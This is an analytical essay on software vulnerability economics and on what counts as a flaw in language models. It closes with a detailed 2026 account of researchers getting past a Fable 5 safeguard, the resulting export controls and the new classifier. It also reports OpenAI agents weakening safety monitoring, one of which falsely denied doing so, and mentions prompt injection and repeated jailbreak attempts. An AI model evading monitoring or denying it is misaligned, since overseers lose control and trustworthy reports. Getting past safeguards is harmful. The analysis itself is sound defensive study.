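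Over three years, researchers used the testing tool Csmith to find and report more than 325 compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong translations. One of them, CompCert, comes with a computer-checked proof that most of its steps preserve the meaning of the program. Csmith found errors in CompCert too, but only in parts the proof did not cover. After about six years of computing time, it had found no errors in the proved part, although it had found them in the corresponding parts of the other compilers.

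The result is good evidence that proof prevents errors that ordinary development and testing leave behind, since programmers had used some of the other compilers heavily for decades. But a compiler suits this approach unusually well, because its developers can state exactly what a correct translation is, which they had to do before they could prove anything.

### Why a vendor might sell first and fix later

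If these methods work, vendors could use them more and release their products later. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models why a vendor may rationally choose not to. The main reason is that a patch costs about the same to write however many people install it.

In an invented example, a vendor can delay its release by a month to remove ten flaws. The extra testing costs $100,000, and the vendor loses $1 of profit per customer because of the delay. If it releases the program now, it must later write ten patches at $30,000 each. The last column shows the cost for a physical product with the same flaws, if the manufacturer must spend $50 to repair each copy.

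| Customers | Waiting a month | Releasing now and patching | Releasing now and repairing each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 | $5 million |
| 10 million | $10.1 million | $300,000 | $500 million |

The software vendor should wait if it has 100,000 customers but release the program now if it has 10 million. The manufacturer should wait in both cases. The example leaves out sales that a vendor might lose because customers expect flaws. Including them would make waiting more attractive.

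In Arora and colleagues' model, a software monopolist releases a product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Customers benefit from having the product sooner, and the monopolist presumably ignores the part of that benefit it can't charge for. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), an earlier version of the paper, included a competitor. The firm whose product was worth more to customers then released it earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, and invested more in patches. For vulnerabilities, the best release date for society may be later than in these models, because attackers can use a compromised computer to harm people who never bought the program.

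This weakens premise 1 for ordinary commercial software. Some flaws found after release remain because the vendor decided another month of testing was not worth the money, so they don't show what a determined vendor would have missed. The flaws in Windows Server 2003 and in the fuzzed open-source projects are better evidence of that.

### Gaynor's case against fixing bugs one by one

By 2026 AI was finding vulnerabilities faster than many projects could fix them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities to open-source projects, which had patched 75 of them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 patches for flaws of every severity. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

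In July 2026 Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, argued that projects in this position should stop treating each flaw as a separate task. Suppose tools find 100 vulnerabilities a week in a program and its developers can fix 40. The backlog grows by 60 a week, and it would still grow by 20 if they worked twice as fast. If 90 of the 100 share a cause and the developers remove it, the tools will find only 10 new ones a week, and the developers can start on the backlog.

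Gaynor once helped a team whose web application had several hundred thousand lines of old code. Every database query in it was open to SQL injection, because programmers had built the queries by joining pieces of text, some of which came from users. The team wrote a single function that kept the user's text separate from the command, moved every query to that function, and added an automatic check that rejected any other way of querying the database. This fixed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two, without reviewing the queries one at a time, and stopped programmers from adding more.

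On this view, the main purpose of finding a vulnerability is to discover what allowed it. Lipner and Howard gave similar advice in 2005, telling teams to respond to a pattern of flaws by improving their training and tools. The approach could apply widely because, as CSET notes, most newly found vulnerabilities are variants of known types. Gaynor judged that it suited six of the top ten causes of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited in 2025, including the top three.

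Gaynor expects developers who can't keep up with simple fixes to say they have no time for large changes. Gaynor's answer is that they will never catch up unless they accept somewhat slower individual fixes for a while, and that they should make the large change in small steps that each bring some benefit. This is convincing for the old web application, where one repeated mistake caused thousands of flaws and fixing it took days, but less convincing for an operating system. Android needed five years to cut its memory-safety vulnerabilities from 223 to about 36, and attackers could exploit the old flaws in the meantime.

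The patching figures may also make the backlog look worse than it was. Projects usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before its details become public, and many of the reports were recent. Anthropic says companies used one of its publicly available models to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. Mozilla, which has paid staff, fixed hundreds of Firefox flaws in a single month. If AI makes it as easy to fix flaws correctly as to find them, fixing them one by one could keep up with discovery. But CSET warns that a model may block one way of exploiting a flaw and leave its cause in place, in which case the number of patches would overstate the progress.

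Even if patches become easy to produce, Gaynor's approach of removing a whole class of vulnerabilities still has an advantage over patching known flaws, because it also protects against flaws of that kind that nobody has found yet. Gaynor concedes that some vulnerabilities can't be eliminated this way, though better tools can make nearly all of them less likely to recur.

### Whether testing before release is futile

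Testing software before release has been useful. Microsoft's products had fewer reported vulnerabilities after it expanded its security work, and OSS-Fuzz helped remove thousands of flaws that attackers with a fuzzer could have found. Testing also led to much of the work on design, since developers moved to safer languages after they kept seeing the same kinds of memory error.

A test can be useful even if passing it proves little. Suppose careful development leaves a product with two flaws that a penetration test can find, and careless development leaves 20. If the test finds 15, the vendor knows not to release the product yet. If it finds one, the vendor has some evidence that the developers were careful, but learns almost nothing about flaws the testers had no method of finding.

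The software record is therefore consistent with the original argument but not with the stronger claim. Vendors can greatly reduce the number of flaws by testing, but they have had strong grounds to say a particular kind of flaw is absent only when they could define it exactly and build the program to exclude it.

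## Whether attackers have the advantage over defenders

Security professionals often say that a defender must find every flaw, while an attacker has to find only one. In 2026, Mozilla used this claim to explain why attackers had long had the advantage, because important software has too much code to defend completely. Healey (2021), in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, also wrote that attackers had held the advantage for decades. If the claim is right, it supports the prediction that someone will break every AI model, with catastrophic results, since any flaw left after testing would be enough for an attacker to succeed.

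The argument that attackers have the advantage is that a defender must fix every flaw in a system, while an attacker needs to find only one that the defender missed. This holds only if one flaw is enough to do serious harm and the first successful attack decides the outcome. The flaws must also be numerous and interchangeable, so that any of them will serve the attacker and two people searching separately will rarely find the same one.

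### One part-time attacker against an army

The best-known calculation supporting the claim comes from Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*. In its hypothetical example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to steal a list of informers, and Brian has to stop him. The computer runs a large product such as Windows 2000, which has a million bugs, each appearing on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours of testing a year, 10,000 times as many as Paddy.

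A million bugs that each appear once in a billion hours produce one discovery every 1,000 hours. Paddy therefore finds about one bug in a year, and Brian finds about 10,000. After H hours of testing, the chance that Brian has found any particular bug, including Paddy's, is

1 − e^(−H/1,000,000,000).

If Brian tests for 10 million hours, the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%. Anderson prints 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would be right for 100 million hours, so one of his numbers seems to be wrong by a factor of ten. The correction strengthens his point, because Brian tests 10,000 times as much as Paddy and still has about a 99% chance of not knowing about Paddy's bug.

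The result depends on the number of bugs. Suppose that Paddy still finds one a year but the program has N bugs instead of a million, each correspondingly easier to find. Brian's chance of having found a particular bug after y years is then

1 − e^(−10,000y/N),

where 10,000 is the ratio of Brian's testing to Paddy's. The last column of the table assumes that both keep testing the original version of the program.

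| Bugs in the program | Chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug after one year | Chance that Brian has found all ten of Paddy's bugs after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1% | almost 0 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 99.95% |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | almost 100% |

In the first year, the odds favour Brian if the program has fewer than about 14,400 bugs. A defender can therefore beat a small attacker if the defender's advantage in effort is large compared with the number of flaws. The second row shows that the common claim is partly true. After ten years, Brian has a 63% chance of knowing any one of Paddy's bugs, but only a 1% chance of knowing all ten.

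Anderson considered the objection that perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. That leaves 10,000, but each is as hard to find as before, so Brian's chance of knowing Paddy's bug stays at 1%. The change only slows Paddy down, since he would need 100 years to find a useful bug alone, or one year with 100 volunteers. Anderson also thought one fix might remove many bugs, as a new compiler might for a common type of memory error. Or a vendor could make the security-critical part of the system small enough to search completely. He doubted that vendors would do this, because it would make applications harder to write and drive developers away.

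### When both sides search more

Anderson compared fixed amounts of effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens as both sides invest more. In their model, a system has N vulnerabilities, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D. The attacker can use only those that the defender has missed, so its expected number of zero-days is

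A × (N − D)/N,

where neither A nor D can exceed N. The table applies this to a system with 100 vulnerabilities, when both sides put in equal effort.

| Vulnerabilities that each side finds | Zero-days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides invest more in finding vulnerabilities, the attacker benefits at first, because the two sides mostly find different ones. Once the defender has found half of them, further investment by both sides helps the defender, because fewer are left that only the attacker has found. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall along a border. An invader can go round a wall that covers half the border, so completing the wall much more than doubles its value.

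The turning point stays at half if the defender invests more than the attacker by a fixed ratio. Brian has found only 1% of the bugs, so he is far below it. The formula gives Paddy 1 × (1 − 0.01), or 0.99 usable bugs, which matches the calculation above.

The model assumes that programmers add no new vulnerabilities and that doubling the effort doubles the number found, until none are left. The second assumption favors defenders, since Böhme and Falk found that each additional discovery takes exponentially more machines. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern still holds if returns diminish. Even if it does, reaching the turning point could then cost more than any defender can pay.

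They also assume that the two sides' discoveries are independent. If both sides use similar automated tools, they will tend to find the same vulnerabilities, which helps the defender. Attackers can try to avoid this overlap. The essay *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, on the forum LessWrong, points out that attackers concentrate on parts of programs that public fuzzing is known not to reach.

### Attacks that need more than one flaw

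Attackers often need several flaws. Firefox, for example, runs each website in a separate sandbox, a restricted process that limits what the site's code can do to the rest of the computer. Mozilla says attackers therefore try to combine a flaw in the code that displays pages with another that lets them escape the sandbox.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) describes the chance of a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs". An attacker can use one path or another, but has to complete every step on the path. If there are m independent paths, each with k steps, and the attacker has a probability p of succeeding at each step, the chance of a breach is

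1 − (1 − p^k)^m.

If an attacker has a 30% chance of succeeding at each step, the chance of completing a path is 30% with one step and 2.7% with three. With 50 such three-step paths, the chance of completing at least one rises to 75%, but adding two more steps to each path lowers it to about 11%. Extra layers of defence can therefore make up for a large number of paths, provided that the layers fail independently. If two layers use the same faulty library, one flaw may defeat both.

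Detection can reverse the usual claim that a defender must succeed every time and an attacker only once, because an intruder inside a network has to avoid detection at every step. An intruder who must take ten steps, each with a 10% chance of raising an alarm, has only a 35% chance of finishing unnoticed. But an alarm is useful only if someone responds before the intruder has done the damage.

Attackers also have to turn a flaw into a working attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, describe this as building "exploit primitives", small capabilities such as reading a forbidden part of memory, and combining them into a complete attack. About 4,000 vulnerabilities published in 2025 were rated critical, but that year the US cybersecurity agency CISA added only about 240 vulnerabilities to its list of those attackers are known to have exploited.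 *Vulnerabilities and exploits* attributes most of this difference to attackers' lack of time. Some of it must have other causes, since defenders miss many attacks and some critical flaws are in products that few people use. But if lack of time did protect many systems, AI that writes exploits will weaken that protection.

In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor argues that defenders win when breaking into a system costs more than it earns, even if the system still has flaws. Before 2026, Mozilla similarly accepted that some exploits would remain and tried to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, and even those attackers would hesitate to use one on an ordinary target.

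### How much protection is worth buying

Even if a defender could remove nearly every flaw, doing so might cost more than the attacks would. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect something such as a customer list. Let v be the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, and S(z, v) the probability after it spends z. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one. The net benefit of spending z is

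[v − S(z, v)]L − z.

The firm should keep spending until another dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, an attack on an unprotected firm is certain to succeed, the potential loss, L, is $400,000, and the first $100,000 of spending halves the chance of success. The table shows the calculation.

| Spending | Chance that an attack succeeds | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
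|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| $100,000 | 50% | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| $300,000 | 25% | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| $900,000 | 10% | $40,000 | $940,000 |

The firm does best to spend $100,000 and accept a 50% chance that an attack will succeed. If it spent $300,000, it would be no better off than if it had done nothing.

For two broad families of S, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without extra protection. They left open whether this holds in general. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson showed that it does not, by constructing cases that meet all of their conditions but in which the firm should spend nearly 50%. Without one technical condition on the smoothness of S, the figure can approach 100%. The 37% limit therefore depends on the particular curves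 Gordon and Loeb chose, and nobody has shown that real security spending follows those curves.

The model also leaves out how attackers respond. It covers a single period with one threat, whose probability the firm cannot change. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) lets the attacker choose how much to invest too, and finds that the defender should then generally spend substantially more than Gordon and Loeb's model recommends. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses, because a firm facing ruin would reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid it. Their result therefore does not justify accepting a 50% chance of a disaster.

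### When it pays to wait for an attack

Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore developed a model called the **iterated weakest link**, in which the defender gets a second chance. In each round, the defender chooses which of several threats to protect against, if any. The attacker knows what each attack would cost and uses the cheapest one still available. The defender is unsure which attack that is, but learns from each one and can block it before the next round.

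For example, suppose a company has ten possible weak points and can protect each for $100,000. Only three are cheap enough for attackers to bother with, but the company does not know which three. It can protect all ten for $1 million, or wait for each attack and then protect the point that the attacker used. If an attack does $150,000 of damage, waiting costs

3 × ($150,000 + $100,000) = $750,000,

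so the company should wait. If an attack does $300,000 of damage, waiting costs $1.2 million, so it should protect everything first. A company that knew which three points were at risk would spend only $300,000 and suffer no attacks. Better knowledge of attackers can thus be worth more than additional protection.

After British banks introduced cards with chips, fraud moved to places where the chips gave no protection. Criminals could no longer easily use cloned cards in British shops and cash machines, so they used them in foreign cash machines that didn't check the chip. Fraud over the internet and telephone also rose, and many banks then gave customers devices that check PINs for online payments.

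Waiting for an attack before fixing a weakness makes sense only if the defender notices the attack, survives it and can then make the repair. Defenders often miss zero-day attacks, which can go on for months before anyone notices.

A defender that can keep repairing a system may eventually close every route. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) divides a finite set of possible attacks into regions that one patch can cover, because the attacks in each exploit the same mechanism. If the defender has a probability of at least η of discovering a remaining attack in a given region in each round, the expected number of rounds needed to clear all m regions is at most

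1/η₁ + 1/η₂ + … + 1/η_m.

Clearing ten regions, each with a 5% chance of discovery per round, would take at most 200 rounds on average, or at most 400 if each patch had only a 50% chance of working. The limit depends on the number of regions, not the number of individual attacks, which makes precise Anderson's suggestion that one fix might remove many bugs. It does not limit the damage attackers do in the meantime, and a system that keeps changing may gain new regions before the defender has cleared the old ones.

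### The delay before users install a patch

For most software, a flaw remains dangerous after the vendor releases a patch, because many users are slow to install it. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) call publicly known flaws **N-days**, and the period before users have installed the patch the **patch gap**. N-days can be more dangerous than zero-days, because attackers can compare the program before and after the patch to locate the flaw.

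This comparison used to be slow work for specialists, which gave users some time, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits*. SecurityWeek reported that in Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview produced 16 working exploits for patched flaws in Firefox and Windows within hours. Anthropic's public models also produced some when the company turned off their safeguards.

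The effect of faster exploits depends on how quickly users install patches. If the average delay is d days and users install the patch at random times, a share e^(−t/d) of computers remains unpatched after t days. If attackers need x days to write an exploit, the average computer is exposed to it for

d × e^(−x/d)

days. The table compares two groups of users before and after AI speeds up the writing of exploits.

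| Average delay before users install the patch | Time attackers need to write an exploit | Average exposure per computer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3 weeks | 15 days |
| 30 days | 5 hours | 30 days |
| 6 days | 3 weeks | 4 hours |
| 6 days | 5 hours | 6 days |

Users who took a month to install patches were already in danger, and faster exploits double their exposure. Those who took six days used to be nearly safe and no longer are, though they are still exposed for only a fifth as long as the slower group. Many organisations are in the slower group, and *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) cites delays of weeks to months. Organisations often have good reason to wait, because a patch can break other software and needs to be tested first.

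Faster patch writing does little to help if installation stays slow. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* models a world in which people can write exploits and patches instantly, and finds that 30% more systems would be exposed after 100 days than without that ability. If users installed patches five times as fast, the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities would fall by about a quarter. According to a summary of the study, the number of computers exposed on day 100 would also fall by "400 percent". A count can't fall by more than 100%, so this presumably means several times fewer computers would be exposed.

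Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, add a further danger, that attackers attract other attackers. In one version of their model, the number of attackers working on a vulnerability grows at the rate κ = λ − θ, where λ is the rate at which each attacker draws in others and θ is the rate at which each one carries out an exploit and leaves. The defender discovers vulnerabilities at the rate δ and can patch μ of them per month, while γ new ones appear. The expected number of exploits per vulnerability stays finite only if

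δ > κ and μ − γ > κ.

The defender's discovery rate and its spare patching capacity must both exceed the attackers' growth rate. If either falls short, the few vulnerabilities that stay open for an unusually long time attract so many attackers that the average becomes infinite. The real number of attackers is finite, so the condition is best read as the point where losses start to rise steeply. In another version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest, which prevents unlimited growth.

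Cosandal and colleagues also found that speeding up attack and defence by the same factor can leave the defender worse off. Under the formula, one way this could happen is if AI doubles λ and δ but leaves θ unchanged. If λ is 3 per month, θ is 2 and δ is 1.5, then κ is 1 and discovery keeps ahead. After the doubling, κ is 4 and δ is only 3, so discovery falls behind. In Cosandal and colleagues' own example, patching kept up with the attackers but discovery did not.

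In 2026, an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to exploit newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The attacker took control of a first real system in under four hours and broke into at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

### Maintained programs and abandoned ones

Several writers argued in 2026 that if AI could find vulnerabilities cheaply, it would help defenders of some software and attackers of the rest. Mozilla thought Firefox would benefit. When only skilled people could find certain flaws, an attacker could spend months of expensive work looking for one, while Mozilla could not afford the same effort on every part of its code. If a machine can find the same flaws cheaply, Mozilla can search all of its code and fix what it finds.

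In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this would move defenders past the point where they know about half of the flaws. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* gives a best guess that Mythos Preview and earlier methods had together found 70% to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the programs they examined. That looks too high for the Linux kernel, where the Arizona State team reported about twice as many vulnerabilities as Mythos Preview did, although some of them may be minor or mistaken. If the estimate is roughly right for the other programs, their defenders are already past the halfway point, which is the favourable side for them in the model.

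Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* argues that new software will favour the defender, because developers can have AI find and repair flaws while they write it. Older software is harder to defend, because many internet-connected cameras, appliances and industrial machines have no security team and some cannot receive patches. Schneier expects attackers to concentrate on these systems if defenders can find their flaws but not repair them. He is also less confident that AI will repair flaws as easily as it finds them, since a repair requires more testing and a broader understanding of the program.

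The same discovery can protect software that is updated quickly and endanger software that is not. Suppose a browser and a security camera contain the same faulty library. Both are vulnerable, but perhaps nobody knows how to attack either. When an AI tool finds the fault, the browser's vendor patches it, and most copies update themselves within days. Attackers can then learn from the patch how to break into the camera, which may never receive an update.

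*Vulnerabilities and exploits* predicts that defenders will gain in the long run, after a difficult period in 2026 and 2027. It also predicts trouble for small organisations and individuals with weak defences. Attackers used to leave them alone because breaking in took too much skilled labour, but these targets become worth attacking if AI agents do that work. The essay suggests that cybercrime could then cost vulnerable people ten times as much as before, or more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises a similar concern about "trailing-edge" organisations, which rely on old software and are slow to patch it.

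Old systems can get some protection without a patch. Schneier suggests AI that inspects incoming traffic and blocks attacks before they reach the vulnerable program. Attackers may respond by deceiving a system's users or stealing their passwords. Neither requires a software flaw, so a defender who had found every flaw would still have to guard against both.

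## What counts as a flaw in a language model

People can usually agree on whether something is a vulnerability in ordinary software. With Heartbleed, anyone could send a server a false length and get back contents of its memory. Premise 4 of the argument about AI depends on similar agreement for language models, because nobody can count the flaws that survived testing without first deciding what a flaw is.

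### The definition used for software

The CVE Program counts something as a vulnerability if someone can exploit it to harm confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes) or availability (keeping a system working). It also counts anything that lets someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. Heartbleed meets both conditions, because attackers could use the missing check to read secrets, and every server operator has at least an unwritten policy against giving out encryption keys.

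Suppose a user gets past a model's safeguards and the model writes ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Nobody has read the developer's secrets, altered the model or stopped it from working, and any harm happens later, on someone else's computer. OpenAI (2025) likewise assigns CVE entries only to technical flaws that could compromise its own systems, software or data, and asks people to report jailbreaks and false statements by its models through other channels.

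The second half of the definition fits better, because the developer has a policy against writing ransomware. But under another CVE rule, getting past "inherently imperfect detection" is normally not a vulnerability. This rule suits antivirus programs, which people expect to miss some malicious files, and Anthropic likewise expects its classifiers to miss some harmful requests. A classifier misjudging a prompt would therefore usually not count as a vulnerability, although a programming error that made the system skip the classifier on every tenth request would be an ordinary one.

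A working group on AI told the CVE Board, which oversees the catalogue, that most problems arise in applications built on models rather than in the models themselves. For example, an email assistant might obey instructions hidden in an incoming message and forward private mail. The assistant's maker can prevent this loss of confidentiality by limiting what the assistant may send. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips, argues similarly that a model is behaving as expected when attackers recover training data from its answers, and that the fix therefore belongs in the surrounding system. NVIDIA has an interest in this view because it also publishes models, and the view leaves most of the repairs to its customers.

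The CVE definition also fits models badly because they have no exact specification. CompCert's developers could state precisely what a correct translation was. For Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic instead describes four categories of requests. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk uses, such as writing exploits, and allow benign uses, such as debugging. Anthropic expects them to allow many requests in the fourth category, low-risk uses, but block a large fraction as a precaution. Either answering or refusing a low-risk request is therefore consistent with the description.

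One boundary depends on other companies' products. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. If a competitor releases a better model, an answer that used to count as a failure may become acceptable without any change to Fable 5.

A model's outputs also vary between runs, because models usually generate text partly at random. The same prompt may get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. If a prompt succeeds in 1% of independent attempts, a tester who tries it 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing only refusals, while an attacker who tries it 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. Whether this is a flaw depends on what rate the developer will accept and whether anyone would notice 300 attempts. Some software faults are intermittent too, such as those that depend on the timing of two operations,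 but a programmer who finds the cause can point to the mistake in the code.

Finally, whether an answer is harmful can depend on who asked for it and why. Breaking into a network may be a crime, or it may be a security test that the network's owner has paid for. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model, but the same exploit counts as a success if Mythos 5 writes it for an approved defender and a failure if Fable 5 writes it for a stranger. Ordinary programs also give different users different rights, but they can check a password. A classifier has to judge mostly from the conversation, where an attacker can claim to be a defender.

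### Behaviour outside the developer's intent

In 2024 Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee proposed the broader term **flaw** in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, a paper for the AIES conference on AI and ethics. They define it, roughly, as unexpected behaviour by a model that falls outside the intent and scope its designers have set. A flaw need not involve an attacker or damage to a computer system, so the term covers a lending model that treats two groups of applicants unfairly as well as a chatbot that writes ransomware. The definition requires a developer to state the model's purpose but not to write an exact specification.

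"Unintended" is a better word than "unexpected" for describing a flaw, because "unexpected" can mean "unforeseen". When it released Fable 5, Anthropic said that people would probably find jailbreaks. If foreseen failures did not count as flaws, a developer could reduce its number of flaws by predicting more failures.

The definition also depends heavily on how the developer describes the model. A good soup recipe is a flaw in a model described as a tool for programming questions, but not in the same model described only as a general assistant, because hardly anything falls outside that scope. Cattell and his colleagues propose more detailed documentation of each model's purpose, a way to widen the scope as people learn of new problems, and an independent panel to settle disputes. A panel would stop developers from judging their own models alone, but it would still have to apply descriptions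 as loose as Anthropic's four categories.

The definition excludes some things that matter to users. When Fable 5 refuses a harmless request because Anthropic set its classifiers to be cautious, the refusal is intended, so it is not a flaw. A model built to be good at programming can also be dangerously good at writing exploits without doing anything its designers would consider out of scope.

### Holes, capabilities and propensities

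After a model's release, people may discover a weakness in a safeguard, a capability that the tests missed, or a propensity that appears only in use.

| Discovery | Whether it takes an attacker | Nearest software counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Hole in a safeguard | Usually | A malicious file that an antivirus program misses |
| Missed capability | No, though an attacker may use it | A legitimate tool that someone puts to harmful use |
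| Propensity | No | A rare fault that customers run into |

A hole in a safeguard resembles a software vulnerability because people find it by searching, they can keep it secret, and the developer can respond by changing the safeguard. Evidence about attackers, bug bounties and secret stockpiles is therefore most relevant to this kind of flaw.

A developer can miss a capability because its testers did not use the model as well as later users do. The Arizona State team roughly doubled its discoveries in the Linux kernel by reorganising the search. A test based on the team's first method would have understated what such models could do, even though no safeguard had failed and nothing had malfunctioned. Software has only a weak parallel to this. Attackers often misuse legitimate programs, such as remote-control tools, but the vendor knew what the program could do because its programmers wrote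 each function. A model's developer may not know that a capability exists, and so may not know that a safeguard is needed.

OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, have shown harmful propensities. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. In two cases that ABC News reported that month, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

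Nobody had to trick these agents, so their failures are most like faults that appear in normal use, such as those in IBM's mainframes. Both kinds of problem may show up only when many customers do many different things. The causes are less alike, because an IBM engineer could expect to trace a failure to a mistake in the code. An agent that weakens monitoring may also make later failures harder to find, so the count of reported cases could be too low for a reason with no close parallel in the mainframe records.

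### The Claude Fable 5 episode

In June 2026 a widely used model went offline for nearly three weeks because of a disputed weakness in a safeguard. Anthropic had earlier judged existing safeguards insufficient for a model of this kind and had limited access to a few organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In the month before releasing Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards. None of the testers had found a universal jailbreak. The US government had also tested the model and approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited in Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

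Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that it had at first declined to look for. Anthropic showed their report to Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, who describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known CVEs and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Their method took several manual steps. Anthropic reports that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

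Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials during a call about something else, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. The company needed a licence to give any foreign national access, even inside the United States. It could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that night. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised that the order would force the models offline, Lutnick told him that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

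Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. A US official told Axios that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, found Anthropic's first changes inadequate, and the company then made more. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

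The fix was a new classifier. Anthropic reports that it blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. But the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. If programmers send 10 million harmless requests a day and the share blocked rises from 1% to 1.5%, they face 50,000 more daily refusals, even if no attacker tries the technique. Moussouris later complained that "trigger-happy guardrails" stop defenders and waste computing power.

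When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 identified in the Amazon report, so a blocked user may still get the same result. The new classifier is therefore useful mainly if the technique could have made Fable 5 do things that Opus 4.8 can't.

### Whether Amazon had found a flaw

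Anthropic accepted that the researchers had got past a safeguard but considered the result minor. It concluded that the technique had unblocked only requests that are probably harmless and were blocked as a safety margin. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Opus 4.8 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but others could check it by giving the same code to the same models.

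Moussouris went further and argued that the researchers had not bypassed a safeguard. In her view, they had used the model for the normal defensive work of finding flaws, repairing them and testing the repairs. She thought Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. Freifeld and Shepardson report that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. But by Moussouris's account, the other signatories had not read the Amazon report, so their letter is better evidence of the model's usefulness to defenders than of what Amazon found.

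Moussouris's claim that this was no bypass is hard to accept in the ordinary sense of the word, because Fable 5 refused a request and the researchers then got the result another way. They had found a narrow jailbreak, even if what it unblocked was harmless. Her point is stronger as a criticism of where Anthropic drew the boundary. The definition from Cattell and his colleagues does not settle the matter either, because the answers fell outside what Anthropic meant its classifiers to allow but were not the kind of harmful output the classifiers were there to prevent.

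The government published only part of its reasoning. Lutnick's letter referred to the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he cited a rule about military intelligence users from particular countries but applied the order to all foreign nationals, and did not explain which military uses the models made possible. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and were not required to.

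Unnamed officials gave other reasons. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), one said that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway, and another source said the company had at first dismissed Amazon's finding. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. Fortune (2026) cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. If that was true, officials had a reason for haste that does not appear in the Amazon report.

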